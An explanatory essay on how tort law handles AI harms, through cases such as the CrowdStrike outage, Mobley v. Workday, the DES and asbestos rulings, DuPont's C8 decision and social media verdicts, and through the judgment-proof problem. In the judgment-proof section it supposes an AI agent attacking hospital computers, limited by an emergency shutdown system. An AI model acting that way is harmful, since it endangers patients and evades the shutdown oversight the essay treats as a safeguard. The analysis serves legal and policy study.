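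Judges fear that without this rule one careless act could create liability, in Benjamin Cardozo's words, "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The economist William Bishop defended the rule in 1982 by arguing that a victim's financial loss can exceed the loss to society, because it is often somebody else's gain. If a faulty AI system closes a café for a day, the café might lose $2,000 in profit, but many of its customers will buy their coffee down the street. A developer that had to pay the full $2,000 would be paying for more harm than it caused. Bishop's argument is weaker when the same software fails everywhere at once, because competing cafés are also closed and can't pick up the lost sales.

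The rule has exceptions. An accountant who gives a client careless tax advice must pay for the client's purely financial loss, because the professional relationship creates a duty to protect against it. Users of an AI product sold as a tax adviser could argue that its maker has taken on the same duty. They would have a better case than users of a general chatbot that comes with a warning to check its answers.

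### Distress without other injury

Courts are similarly cautious about negligence claims for emotional distress alone. In *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), a car hit a boy while his mother was nearby but out of sight. She ran to the scene and found him bloody and unconscious in the road. The California Supreme Court held that she could not recover damages for her distress, because she had not witnessed the collision. People can also sue a defendant who caused their distress deliberately or recklessly, but only if the conduct was outrageous and the distress severe.

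A companion chatbot that makes a million users slightly lonelier may do more harm in total than one that contributes to a single breakdown. But only the person who has the breakdown is likely to have a diagnosis, an expert witness and a claim that a court will hear.

Distress is also the main effect of many privacy breaches. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), one US government agency gave another a pilot's medical records, which revealed that he had HIV. The Supreme Court held that the pilot could not recover damages from the government for mental suffering under the Privacy Act, because the Act covered "actual damages," which the Court read as financial loss.

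### The CrowdStrike outage

A 2024 failure of ordinary software shows how these rules work together. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent the computers it protects an update with a programming error. The update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The average loss was $44 million per company and $143 million per airline, according to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024). Healthcare companies lost the most in total, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The estimate leaves out smaller businesses, foreign companies and individuals.

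CrowdStrike's faulty update should in several ways have been an easy case for plaintiffs. Everyone knew within hours which company was responsible, and its president said publicly that it had done something "horribly wrong". Delta Air Lines alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. If that is true, the test would have cost almost nothing and prevented billions of dollars of loss, so skipping it fails the Hand formula by a huge margin.

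The lawsuits have nevertheless brought the plaintiffs very little. CrowdStrike lists the main ones in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, and in a later quarterly filing.

| Plaintiffs | Main complaint | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Misleading statements | Dismissal in January 2026, now final |
| Shareholders suing on the company's behalf | Directors' and officers' breach of duty | Dismissals in March and April 2026 |
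| Airline passengers | Negligence and public nuisance | Dismissal in June 2025, upheld in May 2026 |
| Delta | Gross negligence, computer trespass and fraud | Partial dismissal in May 2025; exchange of evidence under way |

The passengers who sued CrowdStrike over its mass outage had paid for new flights, hotels and taxis, bought extra medication and missed work, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). They lost because the judge held that a federal law deregulating airlines, which prevents states from applying their own rules to airline services, also blocked these claims, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. That reason had little to do with the size or type of their losses. The Fifth Circuit upheld the decision without giving reasons in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026). The passengers then asked all the court's judges to hear the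 case, Chiem (2026) reports in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*. They say some of them suffered stress and physical injuries while stranded.

Delta has the most valuable surviving case. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and says it lost more than $500 million. CrowdStrike replies that their contract excludes indirect losses and caps any payment at single-digit millions of dollars. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta sue for gross negligence and computer trespass, the latter because Delta said it had opted out of automatic updates. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a narrower fraud claim over an alleged promise not to create an "unauthorized back door" also survived. Delta had already withdrawn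 its product liability claim.

Delta's arguments against the economic loss rule did not persuade Judge Ellerbe. The rule stops a party to a contract from using tort law to recover losses the contract already covers. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes the judge's comment that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid the rule. Georgia courts generally refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence, so Delta's gross negligence claim may be its best way past the contract's limit on liability. Delta would still have to explain why it took five days to recover when American and United needed about three. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's old computer systems and its refusal of help.

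By the end of April 2026 the outage had cost CrowdStrike about $196 million after insurance, much of it for lawyers and other professionals. Even if all of that had gone to victims, it would have been less than 4% of the $5.4 billion. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as "immaterial" and says insurance will cover them entirely. It also gave customers "commitment packages", which helped it keep their business.

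Insurance paid some of the victims without making CrowdStrike pay more. Gorelick (2024) reported that the vast majority of the losses were uninsured. But seven of United Airlines' eight insurers paid its claim, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Homesite has refused to pay its $5 million share, arguing that others have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. An insurer that pays a claim can often take over the customer's right to sue, but the limits in the customer's contract still apply.

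It is reasonable to argue that CrowdStrike's customers got what they paid for. An airline can keep backup systems, buy insurance or offer a higher fee for a higher limit on liability, and it may be cheaper for Delta to prepare for an outage than for CrowdStrike to insure every airline's profits. This argument doesn't justify applying the same rules to passengers, who never negotiated with CrowdStrike and could have done little to prepare.

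### Harms that belong to no claimant

Delta and the passengers could at least identify money they had lost. Some harms fall instead on institutions or society, so Smuha distinguishes three kinds of harm. *Individual harm* wrongfully sets back the interests of an identifiable person. *Collective harm* is the sum of similar harms to the members of a group. *Societal harm* sets back an interest that everybody shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law, and can affect people who never encountered the AI system.

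| | Individual harm | Collective harm | Societal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A hiring tool rejects an applicant because of age | It rejects older applicants at a higher rate | Society becomes less equal |
| Loss of privacy | A company copies someone's face from a photograph | Millions of people lose control of their images | People become afraid to attend protests |
| Disinformation | A fake recording deceives a voter | It deceives thousands of voters | The election becomes less trustworthy |
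| Displaced workers | A translator loses clients to AI | Translators' incomes fall | Fewer people learn languages well |

Tort law works best for the harms in the left-hand column and can reach those in the middle one through class actions. Nobody owns the interests in the right-hand column, so nobody can normally claim damages for them. Smuha adds that societal harms often appear late and build up through the repeated acts of many organisations, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. Consent is a further difficulty, because someone who gives up personal data for a free app may be content with the bargain, but a political campaign can use that data to target other people who agreed to nothing.

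Displaced workers have a different problem, because their losses can be large and easy to see. A translator who loses half her income to AI has no claim because competition is lawful, whether it comes from another translator or from a machine. Smuha counts only wrongful setbacks as harm, so ordinary job losses may fall outside her classification. Askell and colleagues include joblessness among AI's "structural" risks, which come from changes to society rather than from accidents or misuse. Part of the translator's loss is also a gain to customers who now pay less, so making the developer pay for all of it would discourage some useful products. Unemployment benefits and retraining can help the translator without proof that anyone wronged her.

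Weil (2024), a strong advocate of liability, describes political disinformation and election interference as "legally noncompensable" in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He prefers taxes for diffuse harms such as climate change, where governments can measure emissions but nobody can trace a particular flood to one power station. He expects harms from AI to be more concentrated and easier to trace. That is plausible for deaths and crashes, but much less so for the harms in the right-hand column. A tax on those harms would also need something to measure, and disinformation can't be measured in tonnes as carbon dioxide can.

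Smuha takes European environmental law as a model instead, because pollution also harms people who cannot prove an individual loss. She suggests public assessments before an organisation uses a risky AI system, an agency to monitor the effects, and a right for anyone to challenge a public body that ignores the rules. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks* finds that the combined effects of lawful AI systems still fall outside EU rules.

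Tort liability can sometimes deter a harm even when nobody can sue over it. If rejected applicants can sue over a biased hiring tool and its maker corrects the bias, society becomes less unequal even though nobody paid damages for the inequality itself. This effect depends on enough individuals having claims. It is more likely for discrimination than for disinformation, since a voter who believed a false story has usually lost nothing a court would recognise.

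### Laws that make small losses expensive

Legislatures can change which losses are worth suing over. One of their strongest tools is statutory damages, sums fixed by law that a plaintiff can claim without proving the size of the loss. In a class action with a very large number of members, modest sums for each person can add up to a large award.

American copyright law normally allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The settlement that followed covered about 480,000 works, for which Anthropic could have owed $72 billion at $150,000 each. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion,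 or about $3,000 per work before legal fees, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

A pirated copy of a book might deprive its author and publisher of $30, so few would have sued without statutory damages. With them, the payment came to about a hundred times the price of the book. That may not be too much, because companies that copy books in secret may often escape detection. But the payment was for piracy, and many authors fear that AI-written books will replace their own. A developer can avoid a similar claim by buying the books, in which case the authors would receive a few dollars for a sale and nothing for the competition.

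Illinois has done something similar for biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) requires companies to get consent and lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that his mother could sue without showing any injury beyond the violation. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle claims over software that recognised faces in users' photographs, and about 1.6 million people received more than $300 each.

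Fixed sums can also produce liability far greater than the harm. In 2023 the same court held that the restaurant chain White Castle had violated the law each time an employee scanned a finger to use a company computer. White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion to 9,500 workers, nearly $1.8 million each. Under that rule, companies had good reason to abandon fingerprint scanners even where workers liked them. Illinois changed the law in 2024 so that repeated scans of one person count as a single violation.

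Clearview AI built a facial recognition service from billions of photographs copied from the internet, and it could not afford a settlement on Facebook's scale. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that instead gives class members a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. If 50 million people shared that sum, each would get about a dollar before legal fees. Because their payment is a stake in the company, the victims also gain if Clearview sells more facial recognition. Attorneys general from 22 states objected, partly because the settlement did not require Clearview to change its behaviour. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had barred the company from selling access to its database to most private companies.

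### Discrimination and reputation

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a statute can help with the knowledge gap. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. He was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night and less than an hour after he applied. He could not see how the software had assessed him. But American employment law forbids some practices that disadvantage a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate, and plaintiffs can use statistics to prove the disadvantage.

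Workday argued that employers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the task of screening applicants. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40 who chose to join. By its own count, Workday's software had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

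AI can make harm spread over many people easier to litigate. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped about 1.5 million women from suing together over pay and promotion because thousands of local managers had made those decisions in different ways. When one program screens every job applicant, older applicants share the question of how it affects them, but chatbot users who received different advice have no such common question.

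Defamation law makes an exception for harm to reputation, another intangible loss. Courts have traditionally presumed harm from some accusations, such as that a person committed a crime, although free speech protections limit this rule. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over AI search summaries that contained the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. Meta settled in August 2025 with Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. But disclaimers and efforts to reduce errors can defeat these claims, as in OpenAI's victory over the radio host Mark Walters.

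A plaintiff must also show that the false statement was about him or her. If a chatbot says that all immigrants are criminals, an individual immigrant usually can't sue, because the group is too large. Dominion Voting Systems, by contrast, could sue Fox News over false claims that its machines had rigged the 2020 presidential election, because the claims named the company. Fox agreed in 2023 to pay it $787.5 million. If the claims had blamed unnamed officials instead, they could have damaged trust in elections just as much without giving anyone grounds to sue.

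### Public nuisance and suits by states

Public nuisance is the part of tort law closest to Smuha's idea of a shared interest. It covers unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as the right to use a road or a river. A government can sue on everyone's behalf. The court can then order the defendant to stop the interference or pay to repair its effects, without working out what each resident lost.

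Private plaintiffs who sue for public nuisance must show an injury different in kind from everybody else's. After part of a building collapsed in New York in 1997, the city closed several blocks of Madison Avenue for about two weeks. The state's highest court rejected nuisance claims from businesses that had lost customers, because the whole neighbourhood had suffered in the same way. The more widely a harm spreads, the harder this test is to meet, so public nuisance cases depend heavily on governments that are willing to sue.

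Governments have successfully used public nuisance law against companies that made or sold opioid painkillers. Settlements of opioid suits, many of which relied on public nuisance, exceed $50 billion. Courts disagree about how far the law extends. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, but in 2021 the state's supreme court reversed the award, holding that public nuisance does not cover making and selling lawful products. An AI developer would make the same argument. In a case about disinformation, it could add that a right to accurate public debate is much harder to define than a right to use a road, and that the First Amendment protects many false statements.

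Attorneys general can avoid some of these difficulties by suing under statutes. Such cases need no class of plaintiffs, and an arbitration clause between a company and its users does not bind the state. Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric privacy law, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over facial recognition, more than twice what Facebook paid in Illinois. Florida and eight other states are using laws against deception in their suits against OpenAI.

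Government lawsuits depend on an official choosing to bring them. State offices have limited budgets, and politics also affects which cases officials pursue. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintentional discrimination, the theory behind Mobley's suit, which left more of that work to private plaintiffs and the states. Disinformation is even harder to address this way, because most state attorneys general are elected, and one whose party gained votes from a false story has little reason to sue over it.

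## What happens to harms that appear years later?

Some harms are large enough to sue over but take years to appear or to trace to a cause. Asbestos, for example, can cause cancer 20 to 50 years after someone breathes in its fibres. The victim may have a claim worth millions of dollars, but a company has little financial reason to prevent the harm if it will have to pay only decades later, or not at all.

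### What a late payment costs the company today

A company that can put off a payment can invest the money in the meantime. If its investments return 10% a year, a payment of $100 million due in 20 years costs it, in today's terms,

$100 million ÷ 1.10²⁰ ≈ $15 million.

If half the victims' claims will fail, the company's expected cost drops to about $7 million. Governments usually discount future harm at a lower rate. At 3% a year, $100 million of harm in 20 years counts as about $55 million today. Society would therefore gain from a $20 million precaution that prevented all of the harm, but the company would spend more on it than it would save in liability.

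| Delay before $100 million of harm | Cost to society, at 3% | Cost to the company, at 10% | Cost to the company if half the claims fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $86 million | $62 million | $31 million |
| 20 years | $55 million | $15 million | $7 million |
| 33 years | $38 million | $4 million | $2 million |

The $15 million would grow to the full $100 million by the time the victims need it only if the company sets it aside, earns 10% every year and stays in business. A company with a 5% chance of failing each year has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years, which cuts the $7 million to less than $3 million. According to IndustryWeek's *Liabilities Now and Long Ago*, courts sometimes make a company pay for what a defunct predecessor did, a form of what insurers call long-tail liability. This helps victims only if the failed company has a successor with money to pay them.

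The people who made the decision will probably have left as well. A manager who plans to retire in five years benefits from this year's profits and will be gone before the lawsuits. Shareholders who foresaw the cost would have reason to object, because the share price would fall at once, but they usually know less about the hazard than the manager does.

### Time limits and missing proof

Victims often have only a few years to bring a tort claim, so it matters when that period starts. In *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), a railway worker had breathed silica dust for about 30 years before lung disease forced him to stop work. The US Supreme Court held that his three years to sue began only when the disease became apparent. Most states now have a similar discovery rule, under which the period starts when victims learn, or should have learned, of the injury. For a child, the period usually doesn't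 start until adulthood.

Many states also have a statute of repose, a final deadline for suing that runs from the sale of the product or the defendant's last act, even if nobody has noticed the harm. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), landowners in North Carolina learned in 2009 that solvents had contaminated their well water. The company they blamed had sold the site in 1987, so the state's ten-year limit had expired 12 years before they learned of the contamination. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (PLD) allows up to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

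Statutes of repose give companies and insurers certainty, and they spare courts from judging events that nobody remembers well. Even a plaintiff who sues in time may find that witnesses have died and companies have thrown away their records. Someone who sues in 2045 over a chatbot used in 2026 may need to test a model that its developer deleted years earlier.

Many delayed harms also have other possible causes. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people get a disease anyway, and that exposure to a product raises the number to 16. Six of the 16 got sick because of the product, but nobody can tell which six. The chance that the product caused any one patient's illness is 37.5%, and courts generally require more than 50%, so all 16 could lose. A patient can win such a case on statistics alone only if the product more than doubles the risk.

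### What courts did about asbestos and DES

Courts have relaxed some of these rules when applying them would have left many sick people without compensation. Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969, using asbestos products from many manufacturers, and then developed fatal lung disease. Nobody could tell whose fibres had caused it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against several manufacturers because each had failed to warn him and a jury could find that each had contributed to the disease.

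The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002 and that companies and insurers had spent $70 billion on them. Claimants kept about 42% of this, and most of the rest went to lawyers on both sides. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and since 1995 the trust that took over its liabilities has paid 10% or less of what each claim is worth.

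The company responsible for an injury was harder to identify in the case of the drug DES. Doctors prescribed DES to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and few daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court introduced market-share liability. A plaintiff who sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug could recover from each in proportion to its sales, unless that company proved it could not have made the pills her mother took.

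A company with 20% of sales might then pay $200,000 toward each of 1,000 awards of $1 million. Its total bill of $200 million would roughly match the harm its own pills had done, even though other companies' pills had harmed many of the people it paid. New York went further in 1989 and made a company pay its share even if it could prove that a particular mother had taken another company's pills. The state legislature had already reopened DES claims that were too late under the old time limits.

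Market-share liability suits interchangeable products, so most courts refused to extend it to asbestos products, which vary in how dangerous they are. California's highest court also limited its own rule in 1988, when it held that drug makers are not strictly liable for the design of prescription drugs, partly because it feared that companies would withhold useful medicines. That fear was reasonable, since ten of the thirteen companies making vaccines for five serious childhood diseases left the market because of rising liability costs, according to the economics website Econlib.

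A third change, medical monitoring, lets people recover the cost of regular check-ups after exposure to a hazard, before they fall ill. The company makes some of its payment years or decades earlier, so discounting reduces that payment less. But this can use up money on healthy people that sick people will need later. That was one reason the US Supreme Court refused in 1997 to award a lump sum for monitoring to a healthy railway worker who had been heavily exposed to asbestos dust.

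### Evidence that companies take advantage of delay

If companies expect to pay for a delayed harm, they can move the hazardous work to a small firm with few assets. By the time anyone falls ill, that firm may have closed. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this in a regression analysis of small-firm entry into American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability for industrial disease expanded. They found that more small firms had entered the hazardous industries, and attributed a roughly 20% increase in the number of small corporations to the wish to avoid liability.

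New small firms are only indirect evidence that companies were avoiding liability, because tighter workplace safety rules in the same years could also have encouraged companies to contract out dangerous work. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states as they introduced strict liability for hazardous waste. Strict liability made accidental pollution releases less frequent and less severe. The number of small firms did not necessarily grow, although small firms may have specialised in riskier processes. Both studies could be right about the hazards they examined, because a spill is usually visible at once, while an industrial cancer takes decades to appear.

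*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents to reconstruct a decision made by DuPont. The company used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that C8 was toxic and built up in the body. In 1984 its employees found C8 in local tap water, and executives met to consider whether to stop using it, install an incinerator to reduce emissions, or carry on as before. They carried on and more than doubled production.

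| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from using C8 | $1.1 billion |
| Harm to nearby residents' health | at least $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements that DuPont later paid | about $100 million |
| Incinerator, including running costs | $18.8 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low, since it counts only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts. Even so, it is about 20 times what the incinerator would have cost. DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion, mostly in 2005 and 2017, but discounting at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8% reduces this to about $100 million. The incinerator made financial sense only if executives thought the chance of having to pay was above 19%. If the same sums, adjusted for inflation, had been due at once, a chance of less than 4% would have been enough to justify building it.

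Shapira and Zingales argue that executives would have expected a chance below 19%. DuPont had to pay only because several unlikely things happened.

- A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies.
- A company lawyer had written candid emails about C8 without realising that plaintiffs could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed claims for medical monitoring, which most states still reject.
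- The plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a study of the residents' health, paying people $400 each to take part. About 65,000 did, and an independent panel then linked C8 to the six diseases.

Even if each of the four events had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%. This argument is weaker than it looks, because almost any chain of events seems improbable afterwards, and another lawyer might have reached the same result by a different route. An amnesty that federal regulators offered in 1991 provides better evidence. Chemical companies sent in 11,000 reports of risks they had not disclosed, four times as many as in the previous 15 years.

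The documents do not prove that anyone at the 1984 meeting did this arithmetic. A memo from the meeting recorded a consensus that C8 was harmless at low levels, though the memo left out important evidence. More revealing evidence comes from 1991, when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of C8 and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". When the news came out, the managers responsible had already died or retired, or the press did not mention them.

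Courts could offset the delay by adding interest to damages from the date of the wrong, and Shapira and Zingales want to redesign the rules for this interest. At 10% a year, a $100 million award would grow to about $673 million after 20 years, which is worth $100 million on the date of the wrong if discounted at the same rate. But higher penalties give a company more reason to hide what it knows, so Shapira and Zingales also propose rewarding insiders who reveal pollution.

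### Social media, from early warnings to verdicts

Social media companies have faced large bills sooner than DuPont did. Instagram opened in 2010. In 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said that only God knew what Facebook was doing to children's brains. In Facebook's internal research by 2019, about a third of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked that research in 2021, and lawsuits soon followed.

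The plaintiffs first had to show that tort law applied to features such as endless scrolling. In 2023, according to McWaters and Stubblefield, a California state judge held that social media platforms are not products but let negligence claims proceed, while a federal judge held that some features are similar enough to physical products for product liability to apply. McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026) reports that more than 2,200 cases were pending in the federal group alone by February 2026.

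The first trial ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found that YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had been negligent, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. Their lawyers repeatedly raised Section 230 at trial, so the appeal may depend on whether Section 230 covers design features such as autoplay.

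Kaley's distress may have had several causes, but California law made it easier for her to win because a substantial factor need not be the only cause. The verdict does not establish that social media harms teenagers in general. A 2023 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

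States have obtained far more money than individuals. A New Mexico jury found against Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, puts the social media verdicts at $375 million. Nearly all of that must come from New Mexico, since Kaley won $6 million. In August Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to restrict teenagers' late-night access and daily time on its apps (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the settlement proof that the prospect of paying works, though other critics doubted that much would change.

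Few other individual claims have reached a jury. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their cases, and so did the first school district. The second Los Angeles trial involved two young women who said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both by the end of October. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that the case ended during jury selection when Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled too. Claims Journal also reports that a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in October for misleading users about privacy and hate speech. Meta says it will appeal.

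Kaley's verdict came more than 15 years after Instagram launched and about eight years after Parker's warning. At a 10% discount rate, a Meta executive who read the internal research in 2019 and correctly predicted the $17.1 billion settlement would have valued it at about $9 billion. The delay therefore removed about half of the incentive, compared with about nine tenths for DuPont. The executive would also have had to guess how likely the states were to sue and win.

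### AI harms that may take years to appear

People who depend heavily on AI companions might find it harder to form other relationships, but the best evidence so far covers weeks rather than years. In a 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and the heaviest users reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But the researchers did not control how much each person used it, so lonelier people may have talked to it more.

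The evidence on loss of skills is clearer, at least in the short term. Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who had practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this. In Poland, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it, and in 22% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of that fall, and neither study shows that the loss is permanent.

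AI's long-term effects on children's development are still conjecture. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nobody has yet grown up with it. Researchers will find it hard to separate its effects from those of phones, social media and changes in schooling, and plaintiffs in any future lawsuit would have the same problem.

Lost skills are especially unlikely to lead to payment. A patient whose doctor misses a cancer can sue the doctor, but tort law does not recognise the doctor's own loss of skill as an injury. Courts have also refused to treat poor education as a tort. In 1976 a California appeals court rejected a claim by a high school graduate who read at about the level of an 11-year-old, partly because many things affect how well a child learns. The developer of an AI tutor could make the same argument.

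A young adult who blames AI companions for lasting psychological harm would have a better claim, especially with a diagnosis. Saved conversations might show which products the person used and when. But if the person used five companions over ten years, the records might not show which one caused the harm, and the products would probably differ too much for market-share liability to apply.

Courts also have a way to shorten the delay for software. Because companies keep updating their products, McGuireWoods sees plausible grounds for requiring them to warn users and add safeguards as evidence of harm accumulates. A user could then sue a developer for failing to act on research published in 2030, even if the 2026 release had been reasonable. But someone has to do that research first, and developers hold much of the data it would need.

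## Why does liability weaken as the possible harm grows?

Even if victims sue in time and prove their case, a company can lose no more than it has. Shavell (1986) worked out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would create $100,000 of liability exactly like one that would create $30,000.

A strictly liable company that can pay for all the harm it does minimises x + p(x)h, where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm an accident would do. If its assets y are smaller than h, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. Reducing the chance of an accident then saves the company less, so it spends less on care. It may also take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility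 can lose only $100 million.

The developer with three hazards had $50 billion in assets, so as a harm grows beyond that amount, the share the developer could pay for falls quickly.

| Harm | Most the developer can pay | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | 100% |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | 100% |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | 5% |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | 0.5% |

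Even these shares may be too high. Most of an AI developer's value comes from the profits investors expect it to make, and a catastrophe could wipe out those profits just when the victims needed the money.

The prospect of losing everything can still be a strong incentive if the developer thinks a catastrophe is likely enough. For a developer worth $50 billion, a 1% chance each year would mean an expected loss of $500 million a year, enough to justify a large safety programme. But the expected loss would be the same whether the catastrophe did $100 billion of harm or $10 trillion.

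Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. In the earlier example, the developer's expected liability for a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe was $5 million a year. Suppose a precaution costing $4 million a year would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer only $2.5 million a year, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, it saves the full $5 million, so the developer takes it, provided that courts would hold the developer liable only if it skipped the precaution. But even under negligence, the developer would not spend more than $5 million a year to halve the chance, although doing so is worth $50 million a year to society.

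### Preventing a disaster and limiting its size

Some precautions make a disaster less likely, and others make it smaller. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, show that a shortage of assets affects the two kinds differently. In their example, better navigation equipment makes a shipwreck less likely, and lifeboats reduce the number of deaths if one happens. For an AI developer, testing might prevent an agent from attacking hospital computers, and a fast way to shut the agent down would limit how many hospitals it reached.

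The developer with $50 billion can halve either the chance of its $1 trillion catastrophe or the size.

| Precaution | Saves society each year | Saves the developer each year |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance, to 1 in 20,000 | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Halve the size, to $500 billion | $50 million | $0 |

A $500 billion catastrophe would bankrupt the developer just as a $1 trillion one would, so halving the damage from $1 trillion saves it nothing. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to limit the damage only if it can bring the total below $50 billion, a cut of more than 95%.

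Even a precaution that achieves this may not be worth buying. Suppose an emergency shutdown system costs $2 million a year and would reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $40 billion. It saves society $96 million a year. With the system, the developer could pay for all the harm, so its expected liability is $4 million and its total cost $6 million. Without the system, it expects to lose $5 million. It therefore saves $1 million a year by staying judgment-proof. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest give the general condition: the company takes the precaution only if its assets are at least

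h + x ÷ p,

where h is the harm that remains, x the cost of the precaution and p the chance of the accident. In this case the threshold is $40 billion plus $20 billion, or $60 billion.

Higher damages can make this worse. A developer with $70 billion would buy the shutdown system, since $6 million is less than the $7 million it would otherwise expect to lose. If courts doubled the damages, the developer would owe $80 billion for the $40 billion disaster. It would then lose all its assets with or without the system, so it wouldn't buy the system. Punitive damages can help when a company controls only the chance of an accident and the size varies, because overpaying for small accidents can offset underpaying for large ones, where the company can't pay more than it has.

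Negligence works better here too. If courts expected developers to have a shutdown system, a developer that installed one would pay $2 million and owe nothing for the remaining harm. Any developer with more than $20 billion would therefore install it. But courts would first have to recognise the system as part of reasonable care, which is difficult for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

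Dari Mattiacci and de Geest also find that a company that skips precautions that limit the harm from an accident, such as lifeboats, may spend too much on precautions that make accidents less likely, such as better navigation, because each accident will cost it more. An AI developer with large but limited assets might therefore test its models heavily but prepare badly for a failure. The prediction assumes that companies care only about cost, and nobody has tested it on AI developers.

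### Evidence from factories and oil wells

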